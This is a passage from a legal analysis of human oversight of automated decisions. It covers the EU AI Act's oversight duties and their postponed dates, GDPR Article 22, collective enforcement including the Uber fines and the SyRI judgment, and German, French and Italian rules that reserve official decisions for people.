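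An applicant cannot waive human oversight, but she also has no right to demand it. If the bank has no overseer, Article 26 does not entitle her to have one review her refusal. Workers may be able to get stronger protection, because Article 2(11) lets member states adopt more favourable rules and encourage collective agreements, through which a union could negotiate a right to a human decision.

### Who can enforce the duties

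National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Data protection authorities have a larger role where the police, border agencies or courts use AI, although enforcement may not interfere with judges' work on their cases.

Since the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising many AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or another company in its group, developed. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities still supervise banks that only use such systems. If a developer sells a hiring tool based on its own language model, the AI Office would check whether overseers can override the tool, and a national authority would check whether the employer had assigned anyone to oversee it.

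Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a benefits agency may be ordered to correct its system without being fined.

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority under Article 85, even if the system has not affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right to a decision under the act. Complainants have stronger rights under the GDPR, because a data protection authority must investigate complaints as far as appropriate and report back, and the complainant can go to court if it does nothing for three months.

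Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority under Article 77. An individual might also sue for damages if national law allows claims for breaches of protective rules, but the AI Act itself does not create such a claim.

### The dates now in force

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The Council approved the amendments on 29 June, and they entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The adopted text kept the new application dates from the Council's March position.

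| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Restriction on police decisions based solely on live biometric identification | 2 February 2025 |
| Complaints (Article 85) and explanations (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27 for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

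White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter (Articles 6 to 27). Article 86 is in a later chapter and was not postponed, so in principle people can already ask for explanations.

People affected by automated decisions may get little from the act yet. Under the amended Article 111(2), it applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this excludes every system now in use, including from the right to an explanation in Article 86. A claimant could answer that the exemption covers only product requirements, because Recital 39 explains it in terms of obligations and certification for new units, and that Article 86 would otherwise have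 no purpose before December 2027. A deployer could also argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies.

The exemption for older systems will last well beyond 2027. According to Recital 39, it covers a type and model of system, so one early sale also exempts later sales of the same model if its design has not significantly changed. For example, if a company sells its credit model to one bank in November 2027, another bank can buy it in 2029 without the new requirements applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private lenders and employers have no final deadline.

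### A benefits agency's fraud-risk model

Suppose that in 2031, after all these dates have passed, an agency pays housing benefit to 200,000 households. A model trained on past fraud cases scores every household each month and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores.

The model is very probably high-risk. Annex III's exception for fraud detection belongs to the entry on credit, and the entry on public benefits has no equivalent, so the agency could not rely on the exception by arguing that the model only looks for fraud. Recital 58 weakens the argument that choosing files for inspection is different from judging eligibility, because it includes systems that determine whether people are legitimately entitled to their benefits. The provider could not call the scoring preparatory either, since the model profiles claimants.

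In the first version of the case, investigators examine the 1,000 flagged households and decide whether to cut any payments. The agency must have a competent overseer, assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell claimants about the model. A household that loses money can ask for an explanation. If the investigators really weigh the evidence, Article 22 does not apply to the cuts. It could still apply to the flag itself if an investigation seriously affects people, for example by delaying their rent. The Dutch data protection authority was worried about this kind of selection at the tax administration.

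In the second version, the software stops payments to all 1,000 households at once, and officials look at a case only when someone complains. Both the GDPR and the AI Act apply. The agency has no contract to rely on, and consent to a public authority is rarely freely given, so Article 22 of the GDPR forbids the suspensions unless a statute authorises them with proper safeguards, however good the overseer is. Under Recital 63 of the AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation, and Recital 10 preserves people's rights concerning solely automated decisions.

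If the agency replaces the model with a fixed rule that stops payment when declared income differs from the tax office's figure by more than €500, only Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because the rule is not an AI system. If the agency instead uses a model to forecast which postcodes will produce the most errors, and sends more inspectors there, it evaluates no particular person. Neither law is then likely to help the residents, even though they will receive more inspections than other people.

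| What the software does | Oversight duties under the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Scores households, and investigators decide | Apply | Does not apply to cuts that investigators really weigh |
| Scores households and stops payments | Apply | Applies |
| Stops payments under a fixed rule | Do not apply | Applies |
| Forecasts errors by postcode | Probably do not apply | Does not apply |

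The second version also shows how differently the two laws address mistakes. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 suspensions are mistaken and 60 of the affected households complain. If the statute provides for human intervention, as it must, officials can restore up to 60 payments. An overseer who notices how many complaints succeed can halt the model, which protects the households it would have flagged the next month. Neither step alone restores the other 240 payments.

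If the agency put the model into service in 2025 and has not significantly changed its design, it has until August 2030 to meet the oversight duties. A household whose payments stop in 2028 would therefore have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

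## Enforcing the right for many people at once

In the benefits agency example, software wrongly suspended payments to 300 households, and only 60 complained. The other 240 went without their payments because nobody had to look at their files. Organisations, regulators and courts can sometimes act for people who do not complain, but somebody first has to discover that software made the decisions.

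### Finding out that software decided

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people about solely automated decisions. The notice is usually in a privacy policy that few people read, and a controller that believes its staff make the decisions will not give this notice. After a decision, a person can use Article 15 to request a copy of her data and, if the decision was solely automated, meaningful information about the logic involved.

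The Court of Justice explained how much information a person can expect about an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet gave her some information about her score, which suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then refused to act because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had told her enough. She challenged the refusal, and a Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2022.

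The Court held that the explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data must be understandable to her, so a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could instead show how much different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when an answer would reveal a trade secret, because a regulator or court has to weigh each such claim.

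Explanations of this kind become more useful when people pool them. Suppose a consumer association collects them from 200 refused applicants and finds that in 70 cases a different postcode would have reversed the refusal. No applicant could have seen this pattern in her own file. The association could not conclude that 35% of all refusals depended on postcode, because volunteers may differ from other refused applicants, but it would have good reason to ask a regulator to inspect the model.

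### Requests that a controller may refuse as abusive

Pooling depends on many people sending requests, often with the same wording and with a lawsuit in mind. The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would have made such requests easier to refuse. A controller could have rejected an access request, or charged for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The preamble also lowered the standard of proof for showing that a request was excessive, and treated overly broad requests as excessive. EDRi objected that controllers could use claims of abuse to refuse requests, delay them or charge for them. A note on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, called the practical effect speculative because the controller would still have had to show abuse.

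Employers had asked for limits on access requests. In its *Stellungnahme zum Digital-Omnibus* (2026), the German employers' confederation BDA complains that employees in a dispute use these requests as leverage and often offer to drop them in return for severance pay. It also points out that the Court of Justice considers a person's purpose in requesting access irrelevant. In 2023 the Court had upheld a patient's right to obtain his dental records, which he wanted in order to sue the dentist.

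An employee who withdraws his request in return for payment from his employer is hard to defend. But the Commission's wording would also have covered a driver who wants to know why a platform blocked him so that he can recover his lost income. Like nearly everyone who asks about an automated decision, he has a purpose beyond data protection. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, the proposal is likely to weaken employees' data rights.

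The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft replaces the purpose test with a test of "abusive intention", which the controller must demonstrate. Its examples of such intention include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, provoking a breach to claim compensation, and sending large numbers of similar requests solely to cause harm. The draft drops the lower standard of proof and the sentence about broad requests. It keeps the duty to tell people about solely automated decisions, even where it relaxes other notice requirements for small businesses.

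If 300 drivers each send a platform the same letter from their union asking why it suspended them, the platform should have to answer all 300. The Court of Justice took a similar view of complaints to regulators in January 2025. An Austrian had sent his data protection authority 77 complaints in about twenty months, and the Court ruled that the number alone did not make them excessive.

Two features of the Council's draft could still cause problems. Its examples of abuse include using a right with the intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company already in court could argue that a request for evidence does this, although the phrase more naturally refers to attempts to obstruct a case. The Council's ground for refusal also applies to every request under Articles 15 to 22, including a request for human intervention, whereas the Commission's clause covered only access requests.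 A parallel change would let regulators refuse complaints on the same ground. A controller that wrongly refuses 300 requests still gains time, because each driver has to challenge his own refusal. As with Recital 38, the governments may have changed these passages before they agreed their position in October.

### Who may act for a group

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation that works on data protection to complain to a regulator or go to court on her behalf. The organisation can also claim compensation for her if national law allows. Under Article 80(2), member states may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, though not to claim compensation. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case that German consumer associations brought against Meta, that an organisation acting without authorisation need not name any affected person, so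 it can challenge a practice before any victim has come forward.

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, also lets approved organisations ask a court, on consumers' behalf, to stop a business from breaking listed EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, and to order redress such as compensation. They need no authorisation from individual consumers to seek an order that stops a practice. Once the duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply, a consumer association could therefore ask a court to make a bank appoint a competent overseer for its credit model, which no single applicant has a right to demand.

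The directive protects consumers against businesses, so a refused borrower can benefit from it, but a self-employed driver usually can't, and neither can a household whose benefits a public agency has stopped. Some national laws cover more people. Since 2020, Dutch law has allowed a foundation to claim damages for a whole group, whether or not its members are consumers. Residents of the Netherlands belong to the group unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to sign up.

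Regulators can act without a complaint. They can inspect a controller, order it to change or stop its processing, and fine it up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching Article 22. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the case and consults the others.

Cross-border cases have been slow. Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises streamlining of GDPR rules for data transfers between countries* (2025) reports that the Council approved a regulation to speed them up. PwC's *Council adopts regulation to speed up cross-border data protection complaints* explains that authorities will use the same information to decide whether a complaint is admissible, wherever a person files it. From April 2027, investigations should normally take no more than 15 months, with 12 more for the hardest cases.

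### The Uber fine of 2026

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The LDH added to the complaint in 2021. The drivers objected to automatic suspensions, to how Uber informed them, and to how it sent their data abroad. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the case went to the Dutch authority, the AP. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AP opened its investigation in April 2021.

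The complaint led to three fines. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the first, of €10 million, to December 2023 and the second, of €290 million for transferring drivers' data outside the EU, to July 2024. The first concerned information and access. Uber had placed its access request form deep within the drivers' app, and the regulator's chairman accused it of putting "all sorts of obstacles" in the way of drivers who wanted to use their rights (*Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*). Difficulty getting their data also makes it harder for drivers to prove that software suspended them.

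The third fine, of €824,990,000, followed in August 2026 and concerned the suspensions themselves. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The AP found that this breached Article 22 and that Uber had not told drivers enough about it. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software flagged drivers for supposedly taking detours to raise the fare, or for accepting trips they did not mean to complete.

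*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Rijo reports that the maximum fine was about €1.78 billion, based on Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion. The AP imposed 46% of that maximum, or about 1.85% of turnover. The fine is the largest under the GDPR for automated decisions and the second largest overall, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 over data transfers.

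Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate. Uber says that fraud suspensions were generally brief, that drivers could appeal, and that the policies are no longer in use. According to TechSpot, Uber says 126 European drivers lost access because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total.

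A driver's chance to appeal does not help Uber on the main point, because human intervention after a suspension leaves the original decision solely automated. The length of the suspensions matters more, since the effect on the driver must be significant. A court might see a ten-minute block differently from one that costs a week's income. Few and brief suspensions could also justify a smaller fine.

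Uber and the AP disagree most sharply on the facts about permanent removals. Stanciuc reports that Uber says it has *never* automated one, which contradicts the AP's finding. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a weaker claim, that Uber *no longer* automates them. The appeal court will need evidence of what employees did in each case, which Uber failed to supply for three drivers in the Amsterdam proceedings of 2023.

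### What the fine did for drivers

The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations. The fine can't have caused this, because the conduct it punishes ended in 2022, but the investigation may have contributed. The fine mainly affects future decisions, at Uber and elsewhere. A platform that considered human reviewers too expensive now has to compare their salaries with a possible fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

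None of the fine goes to the drivers, and it did not reopen any account. The AP examined past conduct, so its findings do not show whether the people who now review suspensions exercise real judgement. A driver who wants compensation has to claim it under Article 82 of the GDPR and prove his loss. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to damages, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

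A driver who earned €120 a day and lost three days' work would have a claim worth €360. Few lawyers would take his case, but 5,000 drivers in the same position could sue together for €1.8 million. But a driver whom Uber suspended in 2018 may be too late to sue, because the usual time limit for such claims in France and the Netherlands is five years from when the person knew of the harm. In competition law, a regulator's final decision proves the breach in the courts of its own country. The GDPR contains no such rule, and a civil court may prefer to wait until Uber's appeal is decided.

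The procedure partly caused the delay. The Dutch fine came more than five years after the investigation began, whereas the new regulation will allow 27 months for the hardest cases. Even a faster fine would not have paid the drivers anything.

### How a court stopped SyRI

On 5 February 2020, the district court in The Hague stopped all use of SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), the Dutch government's system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI linked personal records, such as those on tax, work, benefits, housing and debt, and used a risk model to pick out people for investigation. Authorities used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. They did not tell people that the system had flagged them, and the government kept the model secret, arguing that fraudsters could otherwise adapt to it.

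Civil rights organisations, joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued the state to challenge the legislation behind the system. Dutch law lets an organisation defend a general interest in court, so they did not have to find a household that had wrongly lost its benefits.

The court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the legislation did not fairly balance that aim against the intrusion into private life. Nobody outside the government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against people in poor or immigrant neighbourhoods. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

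The judges found that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but left open whether it was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Officials examined the flagged cases before anyone lost money, so the state could have argued that Article 22 did not apply. Because Article 8 of the Convention does not depend on whether an official made the final decision, the court could examine the model's secrecy and the amount of data it used, problems that an official reading one file could not have fixed.

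The SyRI judgment did not reopen the files of people whom the system had already flagged or award them anything. The court objected to the lack of safeguards in this particular law, which left the state free to pass a better one. In 2024 the Dutch parliament adopted a law on data sharing between authorities that fight fraud and organised crime, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". Lawsuits of this kind can therefore succeed without necessarily giving the public collective human control.

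### Reaching the households that did not complain

The benefits agency's 240 silent households need their money and an end to the faulty suspensions. The available remedies differ in which of these they provide.

| Remedy | Who can start it | Effect on future suspensions | Effect on the 240 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | Each affected household | None directly | Helps only those that ask |
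| Claim for damages | A household, or a group if national law allows | Makes mistakes more expensive | Pays those in the claim |
| Fine | Regulator | Deters, if the law allows fines against public bodies | None |
| Order to change or stop the processing | Regulator | Changes or ends them | Depends on whether the order covers past cases |
| Judgment against the legislation | Organisation or affected person, depending on national law | Ends them until a new law passes | None automatically |

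A regulator's order comes closest to providing both. Under Article 58(2) of the GDPR, the regulator can require a controller to bring its processing into line with the law in a specified way and by a specified date. In a 2024 case about a Hungarian municipality, the Court of Justice held that a regulator can order a controller to erase unlawfully processed data even if the people concerned have not asked. By the same reasoning, a regulator could probably require the agency to re-examine every suspension, although the Court has not decided that point. Erasure alone would remove the fraud flags but would not restore the suspended payments.

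The agency already has the names of all 1,000 suspended households. If officials have dealt with the 60 complaints, 940 files remain. Re-examining them at half an hour each would take 470 hours, or about twelve weeks for one full-time official. The households would not have to know about Article 22 or write a letter. However, the regulator would have to choose this remedy, because the GDPR gives it considerable discretion over corrective measures. An order that only stopped the model would leave the 240 households unpaid.

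## Finding which official decisions national law reserves for people

Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR lets a state lift the prohibition on solely automated decisions by statute, including for its own agencies. National administrative law then largely determines which decisions those agencies may leave to software. These rules bind the agency, so a claimant cannot waive them by ticking a box to accept an automated decision.

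### Germany: no software where the law leaves a choice

German lawyers call a decision *bound* if the statute determines the result once the facts are known. An authority has discretion (*Ermessen*) if it may choose between several lawful results, as when it decides whether to order the demolition of a shed built without a permit. It has a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) if it makes the final judgment on whether a vague legal term fits the facts, as examiners do when they grade a candidate.

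Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), which Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017, an authority may fully automate an administrative act, a binding ruling on a particular case, only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). The broadcasting fee is an easy case because it is a flat charge per household. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern) allows broadcasters to issue fee notices automatically, but only where they have no such latitude. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give only one other practical example, vehicle registration.

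Separate codes govern tax and social benefits, and they allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Tax offices use software with secret criteria to pick out unusual returns for staff to check, and staff also check some at random. Taxpayers can bring in an official before the decision by filling in a special section of the return, whereas Article 22(3) of the GDPR offers human involvement only afterwards.

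Whether a decision involves discretion is a rough guide to whether it needs judgement. For example, a statute may make a permit depend on the "prevailing public interest". Somebody has to weigh the interests, but the authority has no margin of appreciation because courts can fully review how it applies those words. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that some scholars would keep software out of such cases, but that the history of section 35a does not support this view.

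The test can also exclude software from routine work. An authority may formally have discretion but have bound itself by internal guidelines, or the facts may leave only one defensible result. Scholars think automation may be lawful in these situations. Some German lawyers go further and would exclude software only where special circumstances of the individual case might matter. But an authority often has to examine a case to find out whether such circumstances exist.

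According to scholars, a breach of section 35a usually makes a decision unlawful but not void, so the decision stands unless the person challenges it in time. Even if they do, a court may disregard a procedural error that clearly did not affect the result. In a bound decision, where the statute dictates the result, a citizen whose fee was calculated correctly may therefore gain nothing by showing that no law authorised the use of the software. If the software exercised discretion, the flaw is also substantive and may make the decision void.

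### France: no algorithm that rewrites its own rules

In 2018 the French parliament allowed public authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect, to strike the provision down. They argued that the administration would give up its power of judgement to algorithms, especially ones that learn.

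The Conseil constitutionnel, in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), upheld the provision, reasoning that the software would only apply rules and criteria the authority had set in advance, so the government was not surrendering its power to make rules. Each automated decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must explain its main features on request. If a legally protected secret prevents that explanation, the algorithm cannot be the only basis for a decision. A French agency therefore could not stop someone's benefits solely on the output of a secret fraud model. The algorithm may not use sensitive data. If the person appeals to the authority, the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

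The statute requires the authority to master the algorithm and its changes. The Council therefore also concluded that an individual decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and validation. Lanna's *France* (2026) likewise lists full control of the processing and the ability to explain it in detail among the conditions for automated decisions.

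This does not ban machine learning. A housing agency could train a model on past grants, test it, approve it and leave it unchanged for a year. That model would pass this part of the test because it does not revise itself while in use. If it updated its weights every night from the latest applications, two identical families could get different answers a week apart under criteria that nobody had approved. The approved model may still fail the duty to explain, because keeping a model with millions of parameters unchanged does not make its reasoning understandable to an applicant.

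In 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel considered a case in which the students' union UNEF sought access to the algorithms that universities used to select applicants (*Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). The Council accepted that the law could protect the secrecy of the selection committees' deliberations, partly because committees had to judge each application and could not rely exclusively on an algorithm. Universities did not have to publish their criteria, or the extent to which they had used algorithms, until admissions were over.

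Few people challenge automated decisions. The Defender of Rights (2025), the French public body that handles complaints about discrimination and public services, receives few complaints about automation because people see the outcome but not how it was reached.

### Italy: an official who can refute the result

Italy's rule grew out of a 2015 school reform, after which the education ministry used software to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Teachers sent to distant provinces sued. The regional administrative court in Rome rejected automated decisions altogether, reasoning that an algorithm could never provide the guarantees of a proper procedure.

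The Council of State, the highest administrative court, disagreed in April 2019 (judgment 2270/2019). Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) explain in *Italy* that the court accepted software for standardised procedures with verifiable data and no discretion. The teachers still won, because nobody could establish how the algorithm had allocated the posts.

In December 2019 (judgment 8472/2019) the same court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. But it required transparency, non-discrimination and "non-exclusivity", meaning that the algorithm must not be the only basis of the decision. An official has to check the result and confirm or refute it. The court took this from Article 22 of the GDPR but left out the exception for decisions authorised by statute, so the Italian principle is stricter than its source.

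It is unclear how much an official must do. Galetta and D'Ancona also describe non-exclusivity as a duty to select, test and update the algorithm in advance, which one team could do for 100,000 decisions. The Public Contracts Code of 2023, which adopted non-exclusivity for public tenders, requires a human contribution "capable of" controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision. An authority could argue that an official who is able to intervene meets this requirement even if she looks at no file, but a losing bidder could reply that nobody can validate a decision without seeing it.

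Law 132 of September 2025 extended the approach to all use of AI by public authorities. AI may only support their work, and a person remains solely responsible for the decision. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) points out in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that the same law directs authorities to use AI to become more efficient. The official is therefore responsible for the decision, while her employer has a legal reason to increase her caseload. Ben Green expects reviewers in this position to take the blame for other people's choices.

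Italy's rule for courts is firmer. Article 15 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. The article is binding, whereas the EU's AI Act includes a similar principle only in a recital.

Two 2025 judgments show how an authority's description of its software can affect its legal position. In judgment 4929/2025, which the legal directory Chambers summarises, an authority had refused access to documents on farm subsidies that it managed with automated systems. The Council of State held that technical complexity does not justify a refusal. In judgment 4857/2025, which the lawyer Benelli (2025) quotes, the court distinguished algorithmic decisions from algorithms that merely support decisions left "strictly" to people. It applied the traditional view of computers as an aid to the supporting algorithms, which gives an authority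 an incentive to call its system decision support.

### The reserve of humanity

Spanish and Italian scholars have proposed a general principle behind such rules, which they call a reserve of humanity (*reserva de humanidad*, *riserva di umanità*). Its best-known Spanish advocate is Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona. According to a 2025 review in *Noticias de libros*, the central requirement is that AI should never make discretionary decisions alone, though it may assist the people who do. The review also cites a 2023 book by Giovanni Gallone as the Italian counterpart.

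The argument depends on the kind of software. According to the outline of Ponce Solé's *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales* (2024), programs with fixed rules make discretion rigid because they settle in advance what the legislature wanted someone to consider case by case. Statistical systems adapt better, but he argues that they lack empathy and cannot reason from incomplete evidence to the most plausible explanation (abductive inference). He also cites the citizen's right to be heard and to be given reasons.

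The slides *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (Ponce Solé, 2023) refer to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported American missiles. Petrov judged that a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles and reported a false alarm. The case illustrates abduction well but is weak evidence for a general rule, because we rarely hear about officers who trusted their own judgement and were wrong.

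The claim about abduction is weaker now that language models routinely suggest explanations for incomplete evidence. A legal rule that depends on what software cannot do loses its basis once software can do it. Empathy is a better reason when an official meets the person, as in a child protection case. But many officials see only a form, and they may feel more sympathy for people like themselves. Ferrari Zumbini notes that authorities adopt AI partly to reduce subjective bias.

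Discretion is also hard to confine. Ponce Solé argues that no one can eliminate it completely. If some remains in every decision, the reserve might cover the broadcasting fee as well. German law already allows officials to exercise discretion in advance. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that lawyers treat traffic lights, and motorway speed limits that algorithms set in real time, as general administrative orders. There is little reason for an official to consider each red light, since the stakes are small and drivers have no individual circumstances to weigh.

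Accountability is the argument for reserving decisions for people that better software weakens least. A court can question an official, a superior can discipline her, and Article 28 of the Italian constitution makes public employees directly responsible for acts that violate rights. This accountability does not depend on whether she judges better than a model, but it does require that she had a real say in the decision, because otherwise reserving it for a person only provides someone to punish.

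Spanish law has no general rule reserving discretionary decisions for people. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires an authority to name the bodies responsible for programming and supervising an automated procedure, and for answering challenges to it, but does not bar the automation of discretionary decisions. Catalonia's 2010 procedure law allows automation only for decisions based on objective criteria.

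### The chain from voters to officials

Under Article 20(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court has concluded that an unbroken chain of legitimacy must connect the people to every official who exercises that authority.

The chain consists of appointments and instructions. Voters elect parliament, parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses the ministers, and the ministers or their subordinates appoint officials. Parliament also directs officials through statutes, and ministers direct them through instructions, for which the ministers answer to parliament. In 1990 the Court said that appointment and instruction together must be strong enough, so strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other. In 1995 it struck down a Schleswig-Holstein law that gave arbitration boards the last word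 on some staff matters in public offices. The Court wrote that the final decision on important official matters belonged to an office-holder answerable to parliament.

Nobody appoints software to an office, so a decision made without an official lacks the link of appointment. Whether instruction can replace that link depends on how completely people have determined the result. If a statute fixes the broadcasting fee and a program sends the bills, parliament has in effect made each decision. Section 35a fits this reasoning well because it allows fully automated decisions only when a law authorizes them and they involve no latitude.

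Suppose an agency may waive repayment of overpaid housing benefit in cases of hardship. If the ministry programs a rule that waives every debt below €300, its officials have exercised the discretion in advance. A member of parliament can ask the minister why the limit is €300, and the minister can change it. If the ministry instead uses a model that learned from 50,000 old files which debts to waive, no official has chosen the criteria. The minister could switch the model off or retrain it, but might be unable to tell parliament why one tenant had to repay and another did not.

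If the person who decided to buy the model counted as the missing link, any software would satisfy the requirement, including a model that decided every case in the country. The 1995 ruling suggests that this link is not enough, since elected politicians had set up the arbitration boards too. The Court developed these principles for people and institutions, and lawyers still have to work out how they apply to programs. *Demokratische Legitimation automatisiert erlassener Verwaltungsakte* (Herold, 2020) addresses that question.

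### Who can change the rules

| Rule | Legal form | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| German section 35a | Federal statute | The federal legislature; specific statutes can already depart from it |
| French bar on self-revising algorithms | Constitutional Council's reading of a statute | Parliament, subject to the Council's review |
| Italian non-exclusivity | Judgments of 2019, statutes of 2023 and 2025 | Parliament and the courts, within EU law |
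| German chain of legitimacy | Constitution | Only the Constitutional Court, by reinterpreting it |

The German chain is the most durable, because Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids even constitutional amendments that affect the principles of Article 20. The French rule is less secure than its origin suggests, because the Council derived the bar from the wording of the statute, which parliament could delete. The Council would then have to decide whether the constitution itself requires the bar. It would probably be reluctant to give the bar up, since it cited the statute's safeguards as a reason for upholding the law.

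Section 35a is easier to avoid. Bavaria's 2022 digital law omits both of the section's conditions. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, it instead requires regular checks of the algorithms and obliges authorities to offer advice and hearings by non-digital means.

A legislature can drop such a rule, and Austria is considering it. Its procedure act requires a human being to approve every official decision. According to the notes to a draft amendment, posted by the Austrian Parliament, fully automated systems are incompatible with this requirement. The draft would allow them in order to make procedures more economical. In *KI in der Verwaltung*, written for the digital rights group epicenter.works, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) welcomed a legal framework in principle. The government's later bill kept the change. Its impact assessment, the Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung*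 (2026), states that the new rules fall outside the scope of EU law. This is hard to reconcile with Article 22, since many of these decisions will concern identifiable people, for whom Austria will need suitable safeguards.

### Plans, ordinances and statutes

The German and French rules on automation apply to decisions in particular cases. Germany's Section 35a covers administrative acts, including general orders such as traffic signals, but not ordinances or statutes. The French ruling covers individual administrative decisions. If software wrote a regulation that halved housing benefit, neither rule would apply, nor would Article 22 of the GDPR.

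The French ruling offers an argument by implication. The Council reasoned that the government kept its rule-making power because the authority itself defined the criteria in advance. That reason would no longer apply if a model defined them. This is only an inference, and a government that formally adopted the model's text would deny having given up that power.

Other principles apply more broadly. Article 3 of Italy's Law 132 forbids uses of AI that undermine the democratic functioning of institutions, though a citizen would struggle to prove that a particular ministry's drafting tool does so. The reserve of humanity extends to general rules, since the review in *Noticias de libros* includes approving a town plan and a planning ordinance among its examples of decisions that people must make. The German chain covers all state authority, including ordinances and statutes. Article 25 of the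 ICCPR, on taking part in public affairs, also concerns government as a whole.

These national rules protect some parties that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. A limited company can invoke section 35a if its permit application is refused automatically, and Italy's Public Contracts Code gives bidding companies a right to understand the algorithm used to assess them.

### Decisions that an official only signs

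Section 35a applies only if the procedure is *fully* automated, so a person's signature is enough to take a procedure outside it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that German law has few barriers to software that only advises, despite the risk of automation bias.

Other German rules partly close this gap. A court can annul a discretionary decision if the official failed to exercise discretion, and its written reasons should show what the authority considered. A claimant could once have pointed out that her letter was identical to fifty others. A language model can now write fifty different letters, each mentioning its recipient's children or illness, so the reasons no longer prove that an official thought about them. She would instead need working times, access logs or figures on how often officials depart from the recommendation, which she cannot easily get.

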